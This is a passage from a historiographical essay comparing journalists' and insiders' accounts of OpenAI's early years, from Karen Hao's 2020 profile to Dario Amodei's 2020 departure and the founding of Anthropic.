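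In response to OpenAI's other objections, the note clarified that Brockman grew up on a "hobby farm" and not a farm, that he had gone straight from Harvard to MIT, and that OpenAI published papers as well as blog posts. It did not correct what Hao had written about the Foresight results, the pay levels or the secret project. This doesn't prove those passages right, since a company may have reasons not to discuss a leak, but OpenAI was plainly reading closely enough to catch small mistakes.

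Hao's conclusion was gentler than her introduction. She wrote that OpenAI was full of people sincerely trying to benefit humanity and that there was "still time for it to change".

### Musk's reaction and Musk's exit

Musk replied on Twitter within hours. He wrote that OpenAI "should be more open", that he had no control over it and very little insight into it, and that his confidence in Amodei on safety was "not high". In another tweet he said governments should regulate every organisation developing advanced AI, including Tesla.

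Holmes reported the tweets for Business Insider in *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found*. Neither OpenAI nor Musk immediately answered his request for comment. Musk gave no reason for singling out Amodei, whom Hao had portrayed as anxious and sincere. Inverse noticed the mismatch at the time. It looks odder now that Amodei runs Anthropic, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI, but his later career doesn't show whether Musk had grounds for the remark in 2020.

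The tweets matter to Musk's later lawsuit. Readers of the profile in February 2020 learned that OpenAI had a profit-making arm, had taken $1 billion from Microsoft and, in Hao's view, had let the pursuit of money erode its ideals. Musk responded to it publicly 18 months before the cutoff that determined whether his suit was timely. His tweets don't show that he knew the terms of the Microsoft deal, but they make it harder to believe that the general complaint was new to him in late 2022.

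The profile did not settle why Musk had left the board. Hao did not report his 2017 bid for control of OpenAI. Journalists who summarised the profile gave their own explanations for his departure, which differed.

| Summary of the profile | Date given for Musk's exit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 2018 | Conflicts of interest |
| Holmes, Business Insider | February 2019 | Disagreement about direction, and competition with Tesla |
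| DeepLearning.AI's newsletter | "Last year", so 2019 | A conflict with Tesla's work on self-driving |

Musk left in 2018, not 2019. Holmes probably took the date from Musk's tweets of February 2019, in which he explained his exit. The mistake places his departure a few weeks before OpenAI announced its for-profit company, which may lead readers to assume that he left in protest. Holmes also wrote that OpenAI had raised "billions from donors" including Musk and Microsoft. The donations came to far less, and Microsoft's billion was an investment.

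### What other readers made of it

Most of the press accepted Hao's findings. *OpenAI Under Fire*, in the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, summarised *MIT Technology Review* as reporting that OpenAI had "swapped its ideals for cash", which is harsher than anything in Hao's ending. It also said that OpenAI forbade employees to talk to the press, whereas Hao had written that they needed permission. The newsletter's own verdict was milder. It praised OpenAI's breakthroughs, wished its staff and investors well, and asked all AI organisations to share more and exaggerate less.

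The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) gave the fairest short summary of the profile. It compared the Charter to a religious text that people can twist to fit a new purpose, in this case raising revenue, but noted that Hao "stops short of dismissing its humanitarian mission".

The sharpest criticism of Hao came from people who worried about the same risks as OpenAI. Hao had written that many OpenAI employees subscribed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity. A user on the movement's online forum posted her central paragraph under the title "Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature". None of the ten comments was an official answer from the company.

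One commenter thought Hao had decided to stab OpenAI in the back, found no weak points and "decided to give it her best shot anyway". Another passed on the opinion of Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who had himself criticised OpenAI. Kambhampati thought the profile had the tone of a hit piece but no revelation to justify it.

Kambhampati had a point that the profile's tone was harsher than its content. Hiding research results for six months and grading staff on the lab's principles were not scandalous by Silicon Valley standards. But OpenAI had asked the public to judge it by a higher standard, and Hao was comparing it with its own promises.

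A third commenter made roughly that argument and complained that most replies had not engaged with the article's strong points. The commenter wrote that people will expect a company called OpenAI to be open whatever its Charter says, since most of them will never read it. The commenter also gave an example of hype that Hao had not needed insiders to find. When OpenAI announced the Microsoft deal, it said the two companies would build a computing platform "which will scale to AGI", without a qualifier such as "attempt" or "we hope". Someone else replied that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and the makers of self-driving cars.

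Another reader worried more about the culture than the secrecy. This person called Hao's passage about long hours and research as an identity a "red flag" because people so emotionally invested in their work tend to burn out. On Slashdot, several commenters thought the whole subject of AGI absurd, so OpenAI's secrecy about its plan did not concern them. One asserted that an AI as capable as a human was "as far away today as it was 50 years ago".

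### The same visit, told in 2025

Hao described her three days at OpenAI again in *Empire of AI*, and *MIT Technology Review* published that part of the book in May 2025. The basic account is the same, but Hao added scenes from her visit, a description of what OpenAI did after the profile appeared, and a much broader argument about the AI industry.

In the new version, Brockman greets Hao by saying, "We've never given someone so much access before." He and Sutskever then sit down with her in a glass meeting room, where she asks why anyone should spend billions on AGI rather than something else. Brockman cites climate change and medicine as problems too complex for people to solve alone. She presses them on why solving these problems requires AGI rather than ordinary AI, and on the electricity that data centres consume. Their answers, as she reports them, are friendly and rather vague.

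Hao had this conversation in 2019, so she could have used it in the profile, but a magazine has limited space, and few readers in 2020 would have cared how much power a lab of 120 people used. She printed it in 2025, when the electricity and water consumption of data centres had become a political issue. Because the exchange was recorded at the time, it is reliable evidence of what Brockman and Sutskever had thought about by 2019, but it is not evidence that energy was a central controversy at OpenAI that summer.

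Hao's later account also adds that OpenAI gave her photograph to the building's security guards and told them to watch for her in case she came without permission. She learned this only afterward, so she may not have been able to report it in 2020. It fits the messages she published that year.

The most important new material is an email that Altman sent to the staff after publication. He called the article "clearly bad", though "definitely not catastrophic", and accepted as "a fair criticism" that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality. He defended the changes, including the greater confidentiality, as the way to achieve the mission. He proposed letting the story pass and, a few weeks later, emphasising OpenAI's commitment to its original principles. He also suggested presenting the forthcoming interface for programmers as a strategy for openness and sharing benefits. He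 considered the leak of internal documents "the most serious issue of all", and OpenAI had begun an investigation.

The email is new evidence that strengthens two of Hao's claims. In it, Altman conceded the gap that was her main finding, then proposed to close it by changing what OpenAI said in public. The search for the leaker shows that her sources had good reason to want anonymity. The email also helps explain OpenAI's launch of that interface in June 2020, because it shows that Altman planned to use the product to answer criticism before the product existed. Only passages selected by Hao, who was the subject of the email, are available to readers.

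Hao says OpenAI did not speak to her again for three years. When Big Think asked her in 2025 how the company, which had "quite a few comments" on the 2020 article, had responded to her book, she said it hadn't responded at all. But shortly before the book came out, Altman posted about forthcoming books on OpenAI without naming hers. He recommended two other authors and described one of them, Ashlee Vance, as the only author OpenAI had allowed behind the scenes and in meetings. Hao had also been in a meeting in 2019, when she was reporting for a magazine rather than writing a book.

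Her judgement of OpenAI became harsher over those five years. In 2020 she described a lab that was drifting from its ideals but could still change course. In the book she compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires that take land, labour and other people's work while promising progress. Almost all the reporting she uses to support this comparison, on such matters as data workers in Kenya and data centres in Chile, dates from after 2020. It adds facts about what OpenAI and its rivals became, but gives no reason to interpret her 2019 notes more negatively than she did when she took them.

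Promotional accounts of the book have also made the change seem simpler. The introduction to *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, on the website of the bookseller Porchlight, states that when Hao began covering OpenAI in 2019 "she thought they were the good guys". She may well have hoped they were, but according to the book, when she arrived in August 2019 she already knew that many researchers thought OpenAI overfunded and too fond of marketing, and she soon wondered what it was hiding.

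Hao's recollections of how people talked also need checking against documents. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, she recalled a joke from her early reporting that every employee would define AGI differently, and added that the term "is not actually defined". But OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which Brockman had spent that lunch reciting, defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". The definition is loose enough for employees to have disagreed about it, so the joke may be accurate.

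### How the claims have held up

The profile's claim about money has the best support. Emails released since 2024 show the founders discussing hardware costs and a possible company from the summer of 2017, a few months after the date Brockman gave Hao. Hao also reported that leaders wrote the Charter with a company in mind. That fits a March 2018 message from Kevin Scott of Microsoft about a planned commercial arm, written a few weeks before the Charter appeared.

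Evidence of secrecy at OpenAI is plentiful for later years but thinner for 2019. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped those terms within days. The following year a former engineer, Calvin French-Owen, described how OpenAI divided information between separate chat workspaces. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, he regularly read about products in the press before they were announced internally.

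French-Owen spoke under his own name, which almost none of Hao's insiders could do. But he was describing a company many times larger, with a famous product to protect, and the agreement Piper had seen was from 2024, so neither account can confirm what an intern heard in 2019. The evidence for the instruction to hide the Foresight results, and for its claimed competitive motive, still comes from people Hao did not name. The results were real and mattered a great deal. Three months after the profile, OpenAI published GPT-3, which was mainly a test of what happens when a language model gets much bigger.

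Hao's account of OpenAI's beginnings is less well supported. She wrote that OpenAI had not at first intended such secrecy and had moved away from its original belief in openness. Sutskever's email of January 2016 counts against this, as do his colleagues' public answers from the same winter, which she could have found in 2019. Hao was right that OpenAI had become more secretive and that commercial advantage was a newer reason for it, but the founders' ideals were less pure than her word "erode" implies.

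She missed some important facts, including Microsoft's power to block a merger, which OpenAI had described in a memo two months before her visit. Perhaps nobody she spoke to had seen the contract.

Hao also seems to have missed how serious the disagreements among OpenAI's leaders were. Her profile presents Amodei as the man driving the company's strategy, and he left ten months later. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation that, according to Tech Brew, drew on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI, along with memos Sutskever compiled. The magazine argued that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its commitment to safety as it grew, and that Altman had repeatedly given safety a lower priority than he claimed in public. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, and outsiders have seen only extracts from his notes. But he wrote them at the time, and they suggest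 that he could have told Hao far more than he did when she interviewed him on the record.

### What unnamed insiders could tell her

Hao's method was most reliable when sources gave her documents. The spreadsheet of pay levels, the communications plan and Clark's message are specific, and OpenAI did not deny that they were genuine. The method was less reliable for judging the mood of the lab. Employees willing to defy the press office are more likely to be unhappy than those who obey it, and OpenAI made contented employees even less likely to answer her calls by telling staff to report them. Hao partly corrected for this by quoting people who liked OpenAI, including a former participant in one of its training programmes who thought the staff were "earnestly trying".

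Hao's sources also knew only what their jobs exposed them to. Researchers could describe the instruction to keep quiet about scaling because they had received it. Few would have known how Musk's negotiations ended in 2017 or what Microsoft could veto. The handful of people who did know spoke to her in interviews approved by the press office.

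## Histories written after ChatGPT and what hindsight changed

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, journalists began to write full histories of OpenAI. Steven Levy, who had interviewed Altman and Musk when OpenAI launched in 2015, published a long feature in Wired in 2023. Two books followed in 2025, Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune wrote about OpenAI's origins both before and after ChatGPT, first in July 2019, two days after Microsoft invested, and again in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

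The same writer wrote both articles for the same magazine, so comparing them shows fairly directly what changed between 2019 and 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the 2019 article explains a business deal, while the 2023 article is a feature with room for background.

### Kahn in 2019 and 2023

| Subject | July 2019 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding money | OpenAI "endowed" with $1 billion | $1 billion pledged, "a fraction" received |
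| Openness | Quotes the aim of distributing AI "broadly and evenly" | A promise to "open-source all of its technology" |
| Musk's exit | He reduced his commitment; OpenAI cited a conflict with Tesla | He cited the demands of SpaceX and Tesla; a sidebar mentions a conflict of interest |
| Need for profit | Computing, salaries, rivals' cheaper servers, less support from Musk | Computing, salaries, competition with Google and Meta |

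In 2019 Kahn wrote that OpenAI wanted more money "even with a $1 billion endowment", which makes its search for investors look like pure ambition. OpenAI had in fact received less than $140 million in cash, so it looks more like a laboratory that was running short.

In 2023 Kahn called the $1 billion a pledge and noted in brackets that, according to tax records, most of it never arrived. But he had already used OpenAI's tax disclosures in 2019 to report that Ilya Sutskever was paid more than $1.9 million in 2016. Those returns also report donations, so he could probably have made the correction then if he had doubted the pledge.

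The later article is less accurate about openness. In its launch announcement, OpenAI only encouraged researchers to share their work and did not promise to open-source everything. Altman had made a promise close to that in his interview with Levy, which Kahn may have had in mind, but Kahn describes it as a commitment by the laboratory, "enshrined in its very name", and cites no new document for the stronger wording. His version makes OpenAI's later retreat look larger than it was.

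The 2019 article is also better on Musk. Kahn didn't know about the fight for control, but he reported that Musk, the biggest initial donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018, and he listed this among the reasons OpenAI needed outside capital. His 2023 article omits this connection and says Musk left because of his other duties. Neither article mentions the disagreement with OpenAI's team that Musk had described on Twitter in February 2019.

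Two months after Kahn's second article, Semafor reported Musk's bid to take over OpenAI. Its reporter knew no more than Kahn about how ChatGPT had turned out, but he had found eight people who remembered the quarrel. ChatGPT's fame gave journalists a reason to ask about Musk again, though the report also depended on finding these witnesses.

Kahn's 2023 account improved on his 2019 reporting mainly by describing how Microsoft's investment had affected OpenAI. In 2019 he could only ask Brockman whether the Microsoft deal contradicted OpenAI's ideals and print the answer. By 2023 former employees had told him that pressure to work on language models grew after Microsoft invested, partly because those models had immediate commercial uses. One called OpenAI's talk of safety a "fig leaf for business concerns", citing DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had restricted for fear of misuse and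 then opened up as soon as rivals released similar products. OpenAI told Kahn that careful testing had given it confidence in its safeguards.

### Games, robots and language models

In the 2019 article, Kahn listed OpenAI's achievements in roughly the order an informed reader of the time would have expected. He began with free software for training and testing AI systems. He then wrongly credited OpenAI with inventing a kind of program that learns by trial and error, a method decades older than the company. He followed these with the team of programs that played Dota 2 and a robot hand that could manipulate objects with unusual dexterity. He put the text generator last because it was the most recent.

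His 2023 history leaves out the Dota programs and the robot hand. It moves from the founding to the cost of training large models, and then to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Levy's feature also gave the language models a central place. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, praised Levy for revealing how OpenAI's staff experienced the discovery of what GPT could do, including Alec Radford's persistent attempts to build a text generator and Sutskever's quick recognition of the transformer, a new kind of neural network.

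Nobody at OpenAI could have told the story that way in its first months. In a February 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI has since released, Sutskever listed unsolved problems and added, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now." Kahn was following the news of 2019 when he put the text generator at the end.

Later histories focus on language models partly because OpenAI itself came to focus on them. Several current and former insiders told Kahn that a broad research programme had narrowed to language after Altman took charge. Sutskever and Altman defended the change, saying the company was concentrating on the most promising route to AGI.

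Readers who know only the language models will struggle to understand what OpenAI did in 2017. Musk treated that August's Dota victory as the signal for OpenAI's next step, and he and Altman asked Microsoft for more servers because of the Dota program. If a history leaves out the video games, the founders' sudden interest in a company seems unexplained, or seems to come from a plan to sell something like ChatGPT, which none of them had.

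The Atlantic's 2023 profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* says that the public "didn't hear much about OpenAI" for years and that Altman's becoming chief executive in 2019 "was barely a story". The claim about Altman is fair, but the one about OpenAI is a little too strong, because the unreleased GPT-2 had made headlines in general newspapers. The profile also places Altman's appointment "reportedly after a power struggle with Musk". The order is right, but a reader could easily assume that the struggle led straight to the appointment, when Musk had left the board a year earlier.

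Where a history begins also depends on the outcome it explains. Kahn, explaining in 2023 how OpenAI came to threaten Google, begins the founding story at a dinner in July 2015 where Altman, Musk and others worried about Google's purchase of DeepMind. In a Wall Street Journal article of March 2026, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin explain why the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic detest each other. They begin in 2016 at a shared house in San Francisco where Dario Amodei lived with his sister Daniela.

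Hagey and Jin describe Universe, an early project that most histories omit. It was an attempt to train AI programs to play games and use computers as people do, and by 2017 it was in trouble. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions, and between 10 and 20 per cent of the staff of 60 lost their jobs. Hagey and Jin include the project because the layoffs horrified Dario Amodei. They cover Musk's own exit in one short sentence, without giving a reason, and do not mention Microsoft's investment.

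### The departures of December 2020

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that "will probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman hoped for "a collaborative relationship" with them for years to come. The post quoted Amodei thanking Altman at a staff meeting and saying that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. It also announced a larger role for Mira Murati, covering research, product and partnerships. Altman said in the post that the company's focus on safety research had "never been stronger".

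Outsiders were already suspicious. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a thread on a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, one reader asked what the new project was, and others used Twitter and LinkedIn to list who was leaving. The list included Jack Clark, the policy director; Chris Olah, who studied how neural networks work inside; and several of the people behind GPT-3. One commenter now thought it more likely that OpenAI was increasing the danger from AI. When Paul Christiano, who led another safety team, also left, someone wondered what safety research remained. Another person replied that Jan Leike had just joined to lead it.

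Commenters on the forum knew little beyond the names of those leaving, but they linked the departures to safety almost at once. This explanation therefore does not depend on knowing how Anthropic turned out.

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" and said it had raised $124 million. The same day, Waters and Kruppa (2021) gave a less friendly account of the split in the Financial Times, in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*. Two people familiar with the split said it "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment, according to a sentence Matuschak copied into his online notes, *Anthropic AI*. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) called OpenAI "something of a Microsoft vassal" and reported that most of the group had left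 between December and January.

Press reports had therefore already linked the split to a dispute over commerce 18 months before ChatGPT, and later writers who present that dispute as the hidden story are repeating them. These writers also treat a series of departures as a single event. Kahn wrote in 2023 that a dozen people broke away in 2021 to form Anthropic. Years later, a commenter on the old forum thread estimated that 90 per cent of the people it mentioned now worked at Anthropic. But Jacob Jackson, one of those people, had left for his own project, and Christiano later founded a separate research centre.

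### Why they left

Amodei's own explanation for leaving has become harsher over time. In a July 2023 interview with Kahn, published as Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he mentioned no quarrel. He said that a group of colleagues believed more strongly than most of the staff that AI models would keep improving with more computing power, and that more computing power alone would not give the models good values. The group trusted each other and wanted to work together.

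In November 2024, Dario Amodei rejected what he called misinformation about why his group had left OpenAI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said it was "false" that they left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, though the deal had caused a lot of discussion. He also denied that they had objected to commercialisation, pointing out that they had built GPT-3 and he had helped to sell it. He wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He added that arguing with other people was unproductive, even if one thought them dishonest.

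By July 2025 Dario Amodei was less guarded. The Decoder quoted him as saying that it was "not going to work" to serve a leader "whose motivations are not sincere". In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that disagreements about safety were "not sufficient to leave", because people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. According to *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), a transcript of the interview, he blamed "disturbing patterns of behavior" and dishonesty. Business Today (2026) nevertheless repeated the usual explanation in its summary of the same interview, saying that concerns about safety and governance had led him to found Anthropic.

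His sister, Daniela Amodei, gave a gentler version to an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026): "We were running towards something versus running away from something." Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, still gave a form of the 2021 explanation, writing that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much at the expense of safety.

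Hao puts the disagreement over AI's danger first. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she calls the split "The Divorce" and writes that the founders of Anthropic took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Altman did. Amodei thought Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear were immoral because they could endanger humanity, though elsewhere they might have passed for ordinary executive behaviour. According to Fortune (2025), Hao also reports that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

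Her account reconciles several of the others. Amodei could accept a deal with Microsoft and still object to how Altman handled it, so his 2024 denial doesn't refute the two sources who spoke to the Financial Times. They said only that the differences followed the investment.

Hagey and Jin add disputes over power and credit, and their account is unflattering to both sides. They report that after Musk left, Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did the job badly. When OpenAI began work on language models, Brockman wanted to join, but the Amodeis refused. Dario told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Dario was also angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to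 meet Barack Obama without him.

Altman addressed these rivalries in an email to the board in November 2019. He wrote that Dario Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of organising complaints about him to the board. He named another executive as his source, but when Daniela called that executive into the room, she said she knew nothing about it. According to the Journal, Altman then denied having made the claim, and the Amodeis began to shout. Altman has said that he accused them only of "political behavior".

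In March 2020, OpenAI's executives reviewed one another in writing at Altman's request. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of using bureaucratic procedures to get her way. Altman called the review "tough but fair", and she answered it point by point. At about the same time, *MIT Technology Review* published Hao's profile of OpenAI, in which Dario Amodei calmly explained its research strategy.

When Altman later went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would need to report to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo comparing companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good, and recommended a mix of 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. If the Journal describes the memo accurately, OpenAI's bland statement about less product and more research was true, but it left out the reasons that would have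 embarrassed everyone involved.

The quarrels over power and credit are the most important new evidence about the split, though much of it comes from people with a side to defend. Amodei's charge of dishonesty is harder to judge because he made it most openly in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic was competing fiercely with OpenAI. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's brand strategy, known internally as the "healthy alternative", likens its rivals to tobacco firms. Fischhoff and Beyth's students remembered their old forecasts as better than they had been, and Amodei, who now distrusts Altman, might similarly remember distrusting him earlier than he did.

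Records written at the time offer some protection against hindsight. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 drew on notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes its description of memos by Amodei, Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". If the notes are as described, Amodei distrusted Altman before OpenAI and Anthropic became rivals. They do not show whether he was right about Altman or how much his distrust influenced his decision to resign.

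### Three storylines

Most histories of OpenAI's early years follow one of three storylines.

In the first version of the story, OpenAI broke a promise. Its tellers say that OpenAI attracted donors, researchers and goodwill by offering to work for everyone, free from the need for profit, but kept its technology secret and sold it once it had something valuable. Musk made this case in court, and the former employee who spoke to Kahn of a fig leaf made a similar case about safety. Hao describes safety researchers who felt that Altman had taken over their work for the opposite purpose. Research on how models improve with size, and on training them with human feedback, had begun as safety work and ended up in commercial products.

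This version tends to leave out the accusers' own actions. Musk wanted to control a for-profit company, and Amodei helped to commercialise GPT-3. It also treats "the promise" as a single commitment, though Musk and Amodei had different promises in mind. Musk complains that OpenAI stopped being open-source. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that he supported releasing small models openly but was concerned that powerful ones would become very hard to keep safe. If OpenAI had kept the promise Musk remembers, Amodei might have had a stronger reason to leave.

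The second storyline is that OpenAI never intended to be fully open. Ben Recht, the Berkeley professor who dismissed the founders' charitable aims in 2019, takes this view. Merchant calls OpenAI "a rather immaculate product of its time and place", meaning a Silicon Valley that was looking for billion-dollar startups while interest rates were near zero. On this view, the ideals were a way to attract staff and attention, so OpenAI had no sincere commitment to betray. In its defence against Musk, OpenAI makes a milder version of this argument, in which the founders always meant to share the benefits of AI but only some of the science. OpenAI cites Sutskever's January 2016 email to argue that the founders were consistent, though a critic can use the same email to argue that they were insincere.

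People who prefer this version often say little about what OpenAI gave away, including Gym, most of its early research and eventually the full GPT-2. They also credit the founders with more foresight than the emails show. Sutskever wrote in his February 2016 message that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". The founders expected to share less as they got closer to AGI, but that is very different from planning a business around a product they didn't know how to make.

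In the third storyline, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever have all told, OpenAI's leaders kept their aim but changed their methods because research cost far more than they had expected. Sutskever told Kahn that Microsoft's involvement had created an expectation of "some kind of a useful product" but that the core of OpenAI's culture was unchanged. He said safety had once been one team's job and was now everyone's. Brockman argued that the partnership made OpenAI less commercial, since Microsoft already had thousands of salespeople. Murati went further and defended products as a kind of research. She said that OpenAI had feared people would use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but that the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam, and that OpenAI could have learned this only from real customers.

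Murati's point is good, and critics who treat every product as a concession to investors rarely answer it. But she was defending the change in 2023, after the products had succeeded. Cost also explains very little about the departures of December 2020, because Microsoft had already provided the money and OpenAI's leaders were still arguing about who should be in charge, who deserved credit and whether they could believe one another.

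Hagey and Jin's account does not fit easily into any of the three. It describes talented people who disliked working together, and some of their arguments could have happened at an ordinary company. The quarrels had larger consequences because several of those involved thought they were deciding who would control the most powerful technology in history.

### The case for writing late

Later accounts are useful despite the risk of hindsight bias, partly because their writers can usually talk to more people. Hao conducted nearly three dozen interviews for her 2020 profile. For the New Yorker, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to Altman and over a hundred people connected to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

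Witnesses may also have become freer to talk. In December 2020 Amodei thanked Altman in front of the staff, and even a fair reporter covering the departures the week they happened could have had little to print beyond good wishes. In January 2023 many of the former employees who spoke to Kahn still wanted anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared making powerful enemies. OpenAI abandoned its strictest exit terms in May 2024, which probably made some later interviews easier.

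Knowing the consequences helps a writer decide what matters. In 2019 a robot hand and a text generator looked like comparable achievements, and Kahn was right to list both. A historian who gave them equal space today would convey the mood of 2019 but explain poorly how OpenAI became important. Similarly, a vice-president's resignation from OpenAI, then a company of a few hundred people, was minor business news until his new firm became its main rival.

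The usual objection is that a writer who starts from the ending will find signs of it everywhere. Farrow and Marantz often began with the week in November 2023 when the board fired Altman and then took him back, which WNYC reports they see as a key to understanding him. This is a sensible way to investigate the firing but a riskier way to learn about 2018, because a witness who has just spent an hour discussing the firing is more likely to remember early incidents that seem to lead up to it. Documents from the time help correct for this, especially if the writer also looks for ones that don't fit the later story.

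In their opening scene, Hagey and Jin clearly separate a conversation in early 2016 from the meaning Brockman later gave it. At a house in San Francisco, Brockman argued that the makers of powerful AI should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming, while Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman came to see a basic difference between the two companies in that conversation only "years later". Without that detail, readers could easily take the scene as the origin of the whole feud, especially since Amodei later became one of the most outspoken public voices on AI's effects.
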